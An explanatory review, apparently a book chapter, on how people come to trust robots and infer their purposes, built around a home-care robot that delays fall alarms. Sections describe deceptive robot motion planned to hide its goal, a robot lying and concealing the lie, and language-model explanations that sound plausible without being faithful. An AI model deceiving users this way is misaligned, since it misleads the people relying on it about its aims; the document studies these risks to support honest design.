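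With Echo, the trust ratings followed this pattern only partly. After the claimed slip, an apology produced significantly higher ratings than a denial. After the cheer, a denial produced slightly higher ratings, but the difference could be chance, and twice as many people retaliated. Unlike the accountant, whose interviewers hadn't seen what she denied, Echo denied something it had just celebrated in front of the participant.

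Later research offers little support for relying on denial. Kox and colleagues report mixed findings from robot studies on whether denial is a suitable response to violations of integrity. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. They compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and found that none fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after repeated violations and that denials were the least effective.

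Trust is easiest to repair when the robot made an error, because its maker can apologise, say what failed and fix it. Research on people that Sebo and colleagues review suggests that an apology works better when the speaker accepts the blame than when she blames circumstances, and that it restores trust faster when she also promises to behave better. But a promise such as "it won't happen again" is only worth making once the fault is fixed, because otherwise the next missed fall will break it. An explanation may also not be enough after serious harm, since in one experiment with a robot, a verbal justification regained trust only when the failure had milder consequences.

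If the robot carried out a deliberate choice, the woman learns from an explanation that it worked as intended, but also that somebody ranked her safety below something else. Her rating of its benevolence may fall further, as the students' ratings did. That doesn't necessarily mean the repair failed, because if the maker did rank avoiding false alarms above a quick rescue, the lower rating is better calibrated than the old one. To recover her goodwill, the maker would have to change the priority or let her choose the length of the wait. An apology for the time she spent on the floor is still appropriate and might help, since an apology halved retaliation against the robot that cheered.

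The right response to suspected bad faith depends on whether the suspicion is true. If it is false, the agency can truthfully deny it, but a dishonest agency would deny it too. The agency therefore has to add evidence that it couldn't easily produce if guilty, such as records that her daughter or an independent engineer can check. If the suspicion is true, the agency should admit it and make amends. In research on people, larger amends made apologies more effective. Here, the agency could shorten the wait, refund part of the fee and let someone outside the agency inspect the setting.

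### Calling a choice an error

A dishonest agency could also use these findings to choose what to say. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, blaming a sensor left perceived benevolence 1.1 points higher than admitting to a choice. When Echo apologised, claiming a slip ("I hit the wrong button") roughly halved retaliation. That claim was false, because Sebo and colleagues had programmed Echo to freeze every participant.

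Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, tested how a robot could repair trust after deceiving people in a driving simulation. Participants had to drive a friend to hospital, and the robot falsely warned them that it had detected police ahead so that they would keep to the speed limit. When they asked why it had given them false information, it gave one of several answers. None fully restored their trust. A bare "I'm sorry" that didn't admit to lying did better than the other answers, perhaps because people assumed the robot had malfunctioned. This result could tempt designers to have robots hide their lies. When the robot did admit that it had lied, explaining its reasons worked best.

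Suppose the agency tells the woman that a sensor failed, when the agency had lengthened the wait. Her trust might recover, but only because she now has a false belief about the deployer's purpose, which is a new intent mismatch. The false explanation also misleads her about what will happen next. She might move the table so that the robot can see her, fall again and wait another ten minutes.

The lie can also damage trust in the agency more than honesty would have. Sebo and colleagues cite Kim and others' finding that people trusted someone less after a denial that turned out to be a lie than after an apology for the deliberate wrong. They urge caution about any robot that denies what it did or presents a breach of integrity as a mistake. A subtler way to mislead people would be to call the ten-minute wait "a technical setting", which is true but hides who chose it and why.

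Sometimes both accounts are partly true. The table could have hidden the woman for three minutes, and the robot could then have waited another seven because of its timer. An honest explanation would include both figures, because mentioning only the table would encourage her to blame the whole delay on an error.

### Diagnosing the late call

The agency's investigator could work through the kitchen incident like this:

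1. **Ask before explaining.** She asks, "What do you think happened in the kitchen?" The woman says that the robot was filming how long she would lie there, so that the insurer could use it. The investigator asks whose idea that was, and the woman names the insurer. If the investigator had begun by mentioning a sensor, she might never have heard this.
2. **Note what the woman does.** The tea towel over the camera fits her account better than a worry about poor detection, because it makes detection impossible. The alarm button would fit either.
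3. **Find the cause.** The robot's log shows that it detected the fall after 20 seconds and then waited. The settings show that the agency had raised the wait from two minutes to ten in March, and its invoices show a fee for every call-out. No recording of the fall left the robot except the clip sent to the alarm centre, and the alarm centre's contract forbids passing clips on.
4. **Compare the belief with the cause.** The woman is right that the delay was deliberate and served somebody else. She is wrong about who benefited and how.
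5. **Answer each part separately.** The agency can truthfully deny that the insurer received the recording, and show her daughter the log and the contract. It must also admit that it lengthened the wait to save money, apologise in its own name and restore the two-minute limit. An apology spoken by the robot would direct her attention to the wrong party.
6. **Check again after a few weeks.** The investigator asks her to rate the robot's ability, and the goodwill of the agency and the insurer, separately. She also asks what the robot would do if the woman fell tomorrow.

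If this works, the woman may uncover the camera and say that the robot would call after two minutes. She may also trust the agency less than before the investigation because she has learned something true about it, and the agency shouldn't try to talk her out of that lower trust.

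## Making a robot's purpose readable

The woman learned about the ten-minute wait only when she was lying on her kitchen floor. If the agency had told her beforehand, she could have objected or bought a second alarm. Designers can show a robot's purpose in advance through its movements, chosen examples of its behaviour, displays such as lights and screens, and words.

| Means | What it can make clear | What speaks for it |
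|---|---|---|
| Movement | Where the robot is going or what it is about to pick up | People see it as it happens and have nothing to read |
| Chosen examples | How the robot weighs one aim against another | A few minutes of examples can replace months of watching |
| Displays | States that movement doesn't reveal, such as recording | They stay visible without interrupting anyone |
| Words | Who wants what from the robot, and why | They can name the agency, the insurer and their reasons |

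### Movement that reveals the goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two easily confused properties of movement. A *predictable* movement is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. A *legible* movement lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, but write more carefully when somebody else has to read it.

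Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the right-hand one. A straight reach is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. Swinging the hand out to the right is less predictable but reveals the goal sooner.

To plan such a movement, the robot estimates what an observer would believe at each moment. It uses Bayesian goal inference, as observers themselves may do:

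P(G | path so far) = exp(−D(G)) × P(G) / Σ exp(−D(G′)) × P(G′)

D(G) = C + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)

- G is one candidate goal and P(G) is its prior probability.
- C is the cost of the path so far, from the start S to the hand's present position Q.
- V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V(S, G) is the lowest possible cost from the start.

D(G) is therefore the cost of the detour the hand has made if it is going to G, and a larger D(G) makes G less probable.

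Suppose two cups are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Both are equally likely targets at first, and every 5 cm of movement counts as 1 unit. A straight reach to either cup is 41.2 cm long. In the first second of a four-second reach, the hand moves 14.1 cm diagonally, to a point 10 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right. The right-hand cup is now 30 cm away, so reaching it would take 44.1 cm in total, a detour of 2.9 cm. The left-hand cup is 36.1 cm away, so reaching it would mean a detour of 9.0 cm. Dividing the detours by 5 gives 0.58 and 1.79 units, and exp(−0.58) / (exp(−0.58) + exp(−1.79)) is about 0.77. After one second, the observer should already be about 77% sure that the robot wants the right-hand cup.

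| Time | Straight reach: probability of the right-hand cup | Bent reach: position of the hand | Bent reach: probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.58 | 10 cm ahead, 10 cm right | 0.77 |
| 2 seconds | 0.71 | 20 cm ahead, 15 cm right | 0.91 |
| 3 seconds | 0.88 | 30 cm ahead, 15 cm right | 0.96 |

The legibility score averages these probabilities and gives more weight to the early ones:

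Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here G* is the robot's actual goal and f(t) is the weight. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a weight of T − t, the time left in a movement that lasts T seconds. The table has only three moments, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The straight reach scores (3 × 0.58 + 2 × 0.71 + 0.88) / 6, or 0.67, and the bent reach scores 0.85. The bent reach is 46.5 cm, about 5 cm longer than the straight one. The model treats the probability of a path as proportional to exp(−C), so the observer should find the bent path only about a third as probable as the straight one.

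### Do observers see it?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects along a straight or bent path. Some participants first drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the straight path 0.8 points higher than the bent one. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points the sooner they answered correctly and none for a wrong answer. They averaged 6.75 points with the bent path and 5.73 with the straight one, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5.

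Both differences support the theory, but the shape of the path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. HERB's straight path didn't match people's expectations any better than its bent one. The researchers say the person's straight path did, but the printed p-value of 0.28 doesn't support this and may be a misprint. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula works only if C describes what the observer thinks is easy for the robot, and people disagree about that.

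A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. The legibility score sets no limit on how far the hand swings outwards, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped how inefficient the path could be. They tested seven caps with 297 people. Loosening the cap made the dot's goal easier to read up to a cap of 40, but not beyond. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They scored higher on a combined measure of confidence and accuracy with a cap of 40 than with a straight path or a cap of 320. With the loosest cap, they were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

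Exaggerated movement can also take longer. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that infers a person's goal and helps them steer towards it. Legible movement showed users which goal the robot had inferred, so they could hand over control earlier. Their effort fell by 27%, but the average task took 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91. That seems a good trade for someone whose hand tires on a joystick, but a robot on its way to someone who has fallen should take the fastest route.

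The most legible movement also depends on the layout of the room. If there are three cups in a row, a straight reach is already the most legible one for the middle cup, because swinging either way would suggest one of its neighbours. Near obstacles, the planner may route the robot closer than people expect to signal its goal, which could worry a person if they are the obstacle. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that these planners assume an observer who sees everything, whereas a real person sees the robot from one side and may miss part of the movement.

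Someone who meets a robot in a corridor may care more about which side it will pass on than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares movement that signals the robot's destination with movement that signals its passing side. The researchers expected people to understand the passing side faster. As the title indicates, distraction also matters, and someone watching television may not notice a swerve. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a way to adjust legibility, so a robot could signal clearly near people and move efficiently in an empty room. So far its developers have tested it only on simulated reaching tasks, without human observers.

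There is some evidence that legibility affects trust. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) reports that predictable and legible movement improved performance in a physical task people shared with a robot, and suggests that it also raised ratings such as trust or comfort. But the robot's goals in these experiments were objects and places, and even the most legible movement wouldn't show who receives the recordings a robot makes of its user.

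### Teaching priorities by example

A robot's priorities show when two of its aims conflict. Suppose the home-care robot minimises its travel time, but counts every close pass by a person as *w* extra seconds. In an empty corridor, *w* does not affect its behaviour. If the woman is standing there and the robot takes a detour that adds 6 seconds, *w* must be at least 6. If it squeezes past her when the detour would add 20 seconds, *w* can be at most 20. From these two examples, she can predict that it will take a 5-second detour but not a 30-second one.

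Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, automated the choice of examples for a simulated self-driving car. The car's objective was a weighted sum of features such as its distance from another car, its acceleration and its progress towards its goal. A program searched 21,216 traffic situations for those in which the car's behaviour would best reveal the weights. It used Bayes' rule to model a learner who starts with many possible sets of weights and revises their probabilities after each example:

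P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

Here θ is one possible set of weights. The program kept adding the example that most increased the probability of the true set, up to ten examples.

A perfect learner would need only one example, because every other set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried five models of an imperfect learner. The most successful one assumed that people rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

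The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Participants watched the examples, then picked the path that best matched the car's style from four options in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence, which counted against them when they were wrong. People taught with the best imperfect-learner model did better than those taught with the perfect-learner model (p = 0.025), but the researchers had picked the best of five models using the same data, which makes this result look stronger than it is. The best model's advantage over randomly chosen examples could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23).

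People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. They did worse on merges behind than people who had seen no merging. The number of examples barely correlated with performance (r = 0.03). When Huang and colleagues added examples until the car had shown every strategy, their method did beat random examples, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Showing every strategy with randomly chosen examples did not significantly improve performance (p = 0.159).

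A one-sided demonstration of the home-care robot could do similar harm. If a salesman shows the woman three clips of the robot leaving when told to, she may conclude that it always will. If it is built to stay with someone who has fallen, she also needs to see it refuse to leave in that situation.

### Showing the decisions that matter most

An alternative is to show people the situations in which the robot's choice has the largest consequences. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call these *critical states*. On one of their definitions, a situation s is critical if

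max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Q(s, a) is the robot's estimate of the total reward it will collect after taking action a, and t is a threshold. Suppose the woman is on the floor and the robot expects 90 points for calling the alarm centre, 30 for waiting and 0 for rolling away. The average is 40, so the best action is 50 points above it. In an empty hall, where the three options are worth 12, 11 and 10, the difference is 1. With a threshold of 20, only the fall is critical.

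A list of critical states comes from the robot's own estimates, so it can reveal the goal the robot actually pursues. A robot that has learned to keep anyone who is moving in view might list "a visitor is about to leave the room" and omit "the resident is lying still", but the reader has to notice the omission.

Huang and colleagues tested how well 72 participants could spot such errors in a program playing the video game Pong. Participants who saw the program make the wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less (p < 0.0001). When the list of critical states left out an important one, trust ratings didn't fall significantly, although participants showed a weak tendency to take control more often (p = 0.11). Almost half of the participants who had seen a correct list still chose to take control in a critical situation like one the program had just handled well.

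In the main experiment, 60 people judged two programs that steered a simulated car. Their crash rates were similar, but the less-trained program failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. One group saw ten critical states from each program, another watched each program drive for a minute, and a third saw random states. Only the first group took control significantly more often from the less-trained program (p = 0.001). They also tended to give it lower trust ratings, but the differences weren't significant, so a study using only ratings would have missed the benefit of showing critical states.

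People who had seen critical states were also less likely to take control of either program than people in the other two groups. This helps if they had been interfering needlessly, but it would be a problem if a list of well-handled emergencies made them less alert to emergencies it left out.

### Saying what the robot is for

Two models of transparency describe what a robot's words or displays could convey. Joseph Lyons, who also ran the security-robot experiments, says a robot should convey its purpose, its current task, how it makes decisions and what it knows about its surroundings. In his model, it should also convey information about its human partner, such as how the two divide the work and whether it has noticed that the person is overloaded. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divide transparency into three levels. The first covers what the robot is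 doing and trying to achieve, the second its reasons, and the third what it expects to happen and how sure it is.

During the ten-minute wait, the home-care robot could satisfy Chen's levels by saying, "I'm waiting to see whether you get up. Most people do. If you're still down at ten past nine, I'll call for help." The woman would know when help was coming, but not that the agency had lengthened the wait to save call-out fees. Lyons's model is better suited to disclosing that reason because it lists purpose separately, though neither model ensures that the agency is truthful about its purpose.

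In one study, 36 people did household tasks with a home-robot agent through three interfaces. They were more likely to cooperate when they understood the agent's intentions, and the researchers concluded that clear intentions can also bring trust to an appropriate level.

*Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* seems to point the other way, but it didn't measure whether people helped a robot. Its 364 participants watched a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor through a building, and rated the robot and their willingness to use it. In some versions, the robot admitted a limitation while asking for help with the lift ("I can't quite reach the buttons"). This raised liking from 3.24 to 3.77 and willingness to use the robot from 4.26 to 4.57. Stating an intention instead didn't significantly raise willingness, and neither kind of statement changed trust.

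The stated intentions in that study were hardly informative. The robot asked the visitor to press the button "to call the lift", which any adult would have guessed. Viewers who heard only the intentions found the robot's requests slightly less clear than viewers who heard neither kind of statement. The stated limitations explained why the robot needed a person. They also came with friendlier phrases, such as "good thing you're here to do that for me", and statistical analysis linked the greater willingness to liking rather than clarity. The study therefore shows little about what happens when a robot reveals a purpose that people couldn't have guessed.

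A better test would give people new information and check what they can do with it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) does this. Participants play an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks about its plan. The robot may be about to collect two objects, recharge and leave by one of three exits. Participants see its statements and predict what it will do in 12 scenarios. Their predictions show whether they understood the plan, which a rating of clarity wouldn't.

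Displays work well for facts that people need continuously. The woman shouldn't have to ask each time she undresses whether the camera is on. A light could show this, but if software controls it, a fault or a setting meant to deceive could leave the light off while the camera records. A light on the same electrical circuit as the camera is harder to fake. It still wouldn't show where the pictures go, so the robot needs to explain that in words.

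### Explanations that sound right

Language models let robots explain themselves in ordinary speech and answer follow-up questions. Mazzola and colleagues see promise in this, but warn that an explanation can be convincing without reflecting the reasoning behind the robot's behaviour. A model may also invent facts, or talk for so long that it disrupts a conversation. Mazzola and colleagues argue that explanations should suit the listener, since an engineer may need details that would overwhelm a resident. These are arguments in a position paper, not results from an experiment with robots.

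An explanation of a robot's behaviour is *faithful* if it gives the factors that actually produced the behaviour, and merely plausible if it gives factors that could have produced it. Suppose an 84-year-old woman asks a fall-detection robot why it followed her. If a separate program drives the wheels, the language model that produces the robot's speech may have access only to her age and the robot's purpose. The answer "You looked a little unsteady" would then be only a sensible guess.

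Even when the model that explains a robot's actions also chooses them, its stated reason can differ from what determined the choice. Jiang and colleagues studied robot models that contained accurate information about the requested object while the arm reached for a different one. An explanation based on that information would have sounded right but given the wrong reason for the arm's movement.

A tester can check a robot's explanation by changing the factor it mentions. Suppose a robot says it followed someone because they looked unsteady. An actor then walks past it 20 times with an unsteady gait and 20 times with a steady one. If the robot follows on 19 of the unsteady walks and 18 of the steady ones, unsteadiness explains almost nothing. If it follows on 19 of the unsteady walks and only 2 of the steady ones, the explanation has passed one test, though the robot might be responding to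 the actor's slower speed. The tester should also ask the robot for its reason after a steady walk, because a robot that still says "you looked unsteady" is repeating a stock answer.

Designers can reduce the risk by giving the language model the robot's log and settings and allowing it to report only those. The robot could then say, "I detected your fall after 20 seconds. The agency has set me to wait ten minutes." This explanation is less soothing than a remark about letting her catch her breath, but her daughter can check it.

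An explanation can also raise trust without teaching people anything. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot was caring, and those who then thought better of its advice were no better at telling good advice from bad. An agency that measures only trust before and after an explanation could count this as a success, which is one reason to check whether people understood the explanation.

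### Using the same methods to mislead

A robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which movement hides it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied movement that conceals the robot's goal. Their fuller account, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), uses the same goal inference as the work on legibility, but tells the robot to minimise the probability of its real goal:

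minimise ∫ P(G* | path up to t) dt

In the cup example, the hand could swing left on its way to the right-hand cup, mirroring the bent reach. The observer would then give the right-hand cup a probability of only 0.23 after one second, 0.09 after two and 0.04 after three, and the hand would have to move 27 cm to the right in the last second.

People come up with this trick without mathematics. Dragan and colleagues asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a dot. In the drawings from the main scenarios, the dot made an exaggerated move towards the wrong goal in 67% of cases, switched between goals in 14%, and stayed ambiguous for as long as possible in 5%. The planner's paths deceived observers significantly more than a baseline and almost as well as a professional animator's. The exaggerated strategy worked best in a single encounter but lost its advantage when the robot deceived people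 repeatedly.

Deceptive movement may be acceptable in some uses. A feint makes a robot a better opponent in a game, and the researchers mention a robot that tricks patients into exerting more force during physical therapy. They found that deceptive movement could improve people's opinion of a robot but could also damage trust, especially when people thought it was intentional. Some observers explained the deception away because they didn't believe a robot could intend it. In a home, such people could mistake a robot's deception for clumsiness.

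Designers can also run the calculation on a robot's ordinary movements to find paths that accidentally suggest the wrong goal.

The other methods could just as easily be used to mislead. The program that picks driving examples chooses those that make the true weights most probable, but it could choose ones that favour a false set, and every clip would still show the robot's real behaviour. An agency could do this by hand, showing residents only the afternoons when the robot left the room, and they would tend to assume that it always does. The agency could also drop the ten-minute wait from a list of critical states, since people often fail to react to what a list leaves out. A resident is safer if she, or someone who works for her, chooses the situations in which the robot must show what it does.

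## Testing whether people's beliefs match the designed goal

The woman thinks her robot is collecting evidence for the insurer, and her daughter thinks it is there to keep her mother safe. Asking them to predict what the robot will do in a particular situation can show who is closer to the truth, as long as the two purposes would make it behave differently there. Asking them what the robot is for would only record their disagreement. The agency could ask everyone who has one of its robots for such predictions and check them against its record of the robot's purposes.

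### Choosing the questions

The tester first lists the goals that people might plausibly attribute to the robot. Besides the designed goal and the deployer's purpose, the list needs people's mistaken ideas, because a test can easily miss a belief its author never thought of. A dozen open interviews should reveal most of these mistaken ideas. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected observers' ideas about what a learning robot was trying to do. Some were about doing the task better, such as pushing a box quickly, but one observer was "not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind", so the list should also include "no goal".

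The tester then looks for discriminating cases. For the home-care robot, three situations might look like this:

| Situation | If it detects falls | If it monitors her for the insurer | If it keeps her company | If it keeps a moving person in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend visits and walks about while she sits | Withdraws to the hall | Stays with her | Stays with her | Follows the friend |
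| She asks it to face the wall while they talk | Keeps facing her | Keeps facing her | Turns to the wall | Keeps facing her |
| She walks down the corridor alone | Follows her | Follows her | Follows her | Follows her |

Residents' answers about the visit distinguish a belief that the robot detects falls from a belief that it monitors, but someone who thinks it is a companion would also expect it to stay. Their answers about the request to face the wall distinguish the companion from the monitor. Together, the two answers form a different pattern for each of the four goals. The answer about the corridor doesn't help identify the goal, but a resident who gets it wrong may have misunderstood the questions.

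Whoever writes such a table may be wrong about what a goal implies. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of household dilemmas for testing robots, labels each possible action with the value it puts first. It separately checks whether the reactions of the people in the scenario support that label, since the wording of the action alone isn't enough. A tester can similarly ask people outside the study, "If a robot were there to detect falls, what would it do when a friend visits?"

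For these tests, drawings or animations are usually better than live demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of how robots learn people's preferences, showed its test cases in simulation because letting a real robot carry out arbitrary movements is unsafe, and a robot with a safety filter shows people only acceptable behaviour. A tester also cannot stage a real fall to see whether a resident expects the robot to ignore it.

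Each resident then says what the robot will try to do, whether it will succeed and why it would act that way. The question about motives comes last so that it doesn't influence the predictions.

### What 26 answers out of 40 reveal

Suppose 40 residents answer the question about the visit in their first week, before any of them has had a visitor. For simplicity, suppose also that each believes either that the robot detects falls or that it monitors them. Of the 40, 26 (65%) predict that the robot will stay.

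This doesn't mean that 65% think it monitors them. Some people who believe in fall detection will expect it to stay anyway, and some who believe in monitoring will expect it to leave. If believers in monitoring predict that it stays 90% of the time and believers in fall detection 10% of the time, the share *m* who hold the monitoring belief follows from:

0.65 = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)

m = (0.65 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) ≈ 0.69

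With 40 people, the 65% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 15 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 gives a margin of about 18 points for *m*, so the 95% range is roughly 50% to 87%. The agency can conclude that the monitoring belief is common, but it can barely rule out an even split.

By the same figures, about 25 of the 26 residents who predict that the robot stays should hold the monitoring belief, as should about 3 of the 14 who predict that it leaves. A tester who wants to talk to everyone with that belief would therefore miss about 3 of them by visiting only the 26.

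The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **There are only two beliefs.** Suppose 20% of the residents think the robot is a companion, and they too predict that it stays 90% of the time. Then only 49% hold the monitoring belief.
- **The two rates are right.** Some believers in fall detection may expect the robot to stay in case the resident trips while fetching the tea. If 40% of them do, instead of 10%, *m* falls to 50%.
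- **Residents answer from their belief about the goal.** Someone who has already seen the robot stay can answer from memory. Someone who thinks it can't get over the doorstep will predict that it stays whatever it is for.
- **The 40 give independent answers and resemble the other residents.** Ten neighbours who have discussed the robot over tea don't hold ten separate opinions, and the most suspicious residents may refuse to take part.

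The tester can measure the rates instead of guessing them. She tells 20 similar people that the robot detects falls and another 20 that it monitors residents, then asks both groups about the visit. Even if the results are exactly 10% and 90%, the uncertainty from such small groups widens the range for *m* to between 46% and 91%.

The rates also show whether a case distinguishes the two beliefs well enough to use. If believers in monitoring predicted that the robot stays 70% of the time and believers in fall detection 50%, the tester would have to divide by 0.2 instead of 0.8. This would increase the margin of error to 74 points, making the survey useless.

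### Comparing the answers with the design and the log

The engineers say that the robot should withdraw when a visitor arrives, because the visitor can call for help. By that standard, the 26 residents who expect it to stay are wrong. But suppose the robot stayed in the room during 44 of the 50 visits logged the following month. Those residents would then have predicted its behaviour better than the engineers did.

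A resident may correctly predict that the robot will stay but be wrong about the reason. In this case, the resident says "it'll stay to listen to us", but the robot stays because it keeps moving people in view and the visitors are moving about. To detect the false belief, the tester needs a case in which the friend walks into the kitchen and leaves the resident sitting. A robot designed to monitor the resident would stay, but this one follows the friend.

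Studies should score predictions about a robot's ability and intent separately. In the drone experiment by Xie and colleagues, players who thought they were dealing with a robot correctly identified both its ability and its appetite for risk about 61% of the time on average. When the two judgments were scored separately, players were right about its appetite for risk 76% of the time and its ability 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. A player could therefore get the combined question wrong despite judging the drone's intent correctly.

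The tester should repeat the questions after some weeks of use, but with new situations, because by then a resident may have learned what the robot does when a friend visits without knowing why. If half of the residents start with one set of situations and half with the other, the tester can distinguish a change in belief from a difference in difficulty between the sets.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) ran a test of this sort twice. She taught 39 people how two simulated robots behaved on a grid, then asked them to predict the robots' routes in layouts they had not seen. Thirty of them took another test 24 to 36 hours later. While learning, one group only made predictions, another also explained its reasoning, and a third corrected examples of wrong behaviour. The teaching method made no significant difference to the results of either test.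 Narayan nevertheless suggests that explaining and correcting improved retention, because those groups' average number of correct answers rose between the tests while the first group's fell, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.59).

The explanations themselves were more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mainly about what the robot gained or lost by each route, and they generally predicted better than people who copied earlier examples or restated the task. This supports asking residents why the robot would stay. It doesn't show that thinking about gains and losses causes better predictions, since people who are good at such puzzles may both reason this way and predict well.

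Narayan disguised the mud and the charging stations as coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on what they already assumed about robots. That is sensible for a study of teaching, but a study of perceived intent should leave the camera recognisable, because residents' assumptions about it are part of what the tester wants to measure.

### Certifying a robot with a few questions

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which a person tests a robot's values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest exam that a robot can pass only if its choices suit the person. They compare it to a driving test. A robot passes their definition if, for every situation s,

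V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward any robot could achieve from s onwards, by the person's standards, and V(s) is this robot's expected total reward by the same standards. The tolerance ε is zero for exact alignment.

Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled or time spent in water. The robot must also be rational, meaning that it always picks the best action by its own weights. Each comparison between a better and a worse path then gives an inequality that the robot's weights w have to satisfy:

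w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) > 0

Φ measures how much of each feature a path contains, giving less weight to later steps. A robot that satisfies the full set of inequalities is aligned. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so removing the redundant ones leaves a short test.

In one example, a simulated robot crossing an island earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each square of land and 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to certify any rational robot: whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more land, and whether it prefers land to water. The robot can have different weights from the tester's and still pass, as long as its choices are also best by the tester's standards.

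The test is less certain when the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular situations. Brown and colleagues compared three ways to choose these situations. Choosing critical states, where a wrong action matters most, produced many redundant questions. A method borrowed from teaching algorithms picks the most informative paths, and it was the most accurate. Picking one situation for each remaining inequality needed fewer questions than the teaching method but passed more misaligned robots.

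They also tested a simulated driving task in which the tester can't write her values down. A program first asks her to choose between pairs of manoeuvres, then builds the exam from her choices. With a simulated tester, one exam classified every robot correctly using six of the 100 original questions. When real people supplied the preferences in an initial pilot, accuracy fell to 72%. If a robot fails such an exam, its values may differ from the tester's, or the exam may have misrepresented what she wants.

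No matter the questions, observing a finite number of actions can't prove exact alignment if the robot might act differently next time. For example, a home robot that randomly ignores 5% of requests to leave the room would still pass 20 checks in a row about 36% of the time.

To test beliefs instead, the resident takes the test and the robot's documented goal provides the correct answers. The advice about redundancy still applies, since asking about a visiting friend, a neighbour and a plumber may be asking the same question three times. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds, because it requires a test-taker who plans perfectly and considers the same features as the tester. A resident may be thinking about something the robot's reward leaves out, such as an insurer.

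Later work replaces the pass mark with a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a person's ranking of possible outcomes with the ranking that a reward function implies. If there are no ties, their score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs in the same order and Q the number in the opposite order. It runs from −1 to 1. In a study with 11 practitioners who train such systems, access to the score raised the rate at which they chose a reward function that worked well by 41%.

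The score could also measure how well a resident understands the robot's aims. She would rank four recorded evenings by how well she thinks each fulfilled those aims, which gives six pairs. If her ranking agrees with the robot's reward on four pairs and disagrees on two, she scores 0.33. However, every pair counts equally, so putting two uneventful evenings in the wrong order lowers her score as much as ranking an evening when the robot missed a fall above one when it caught a fall.

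### Testing whether an explanation got through

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, address beliefs directly. They proposed four tests of whether people understand a robot's reward after an explanation:

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Says what the robot considers and what matters more | Items shared with the true list, divided by all items on either list |
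| Feature selection | Picks the relevant factors from a list and weights them | The same |
| Preferences | Picks the robot's best path from several | Share of correct answers |
| Best demonstration | Shows what the robot should do by its own standards | 1 − (R* − R) / R* |

R* is the reward for the best possible path and R the reward for the person's path, both by the robot's standards.

As an example of the free-response score, suppose the home-care robot's priorities are avoiding collisions, seeing the resident and saving its battery, in that order. That makes six items: three factors and three comparisons between them. The woman says its top priority is recording conversations, then seeing her, then avoiding collisions. She has two factors right but none of the comparisons. The two lists contain ten different items in total, so she scores 2/10, or 0.2.

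The demonstration score divides the reward of a participant's path by the reward of the best path, which is misleading when rewards are negative. If the best path earns 10 points and the participant's earns 8, the score is 0.8. But if every path loses points, with −10 for the best and −15 for the participant's, the score is 1.5, higher than the perfect score of 1. In such cases, a tester would have to use the difference between the two rewards instead.

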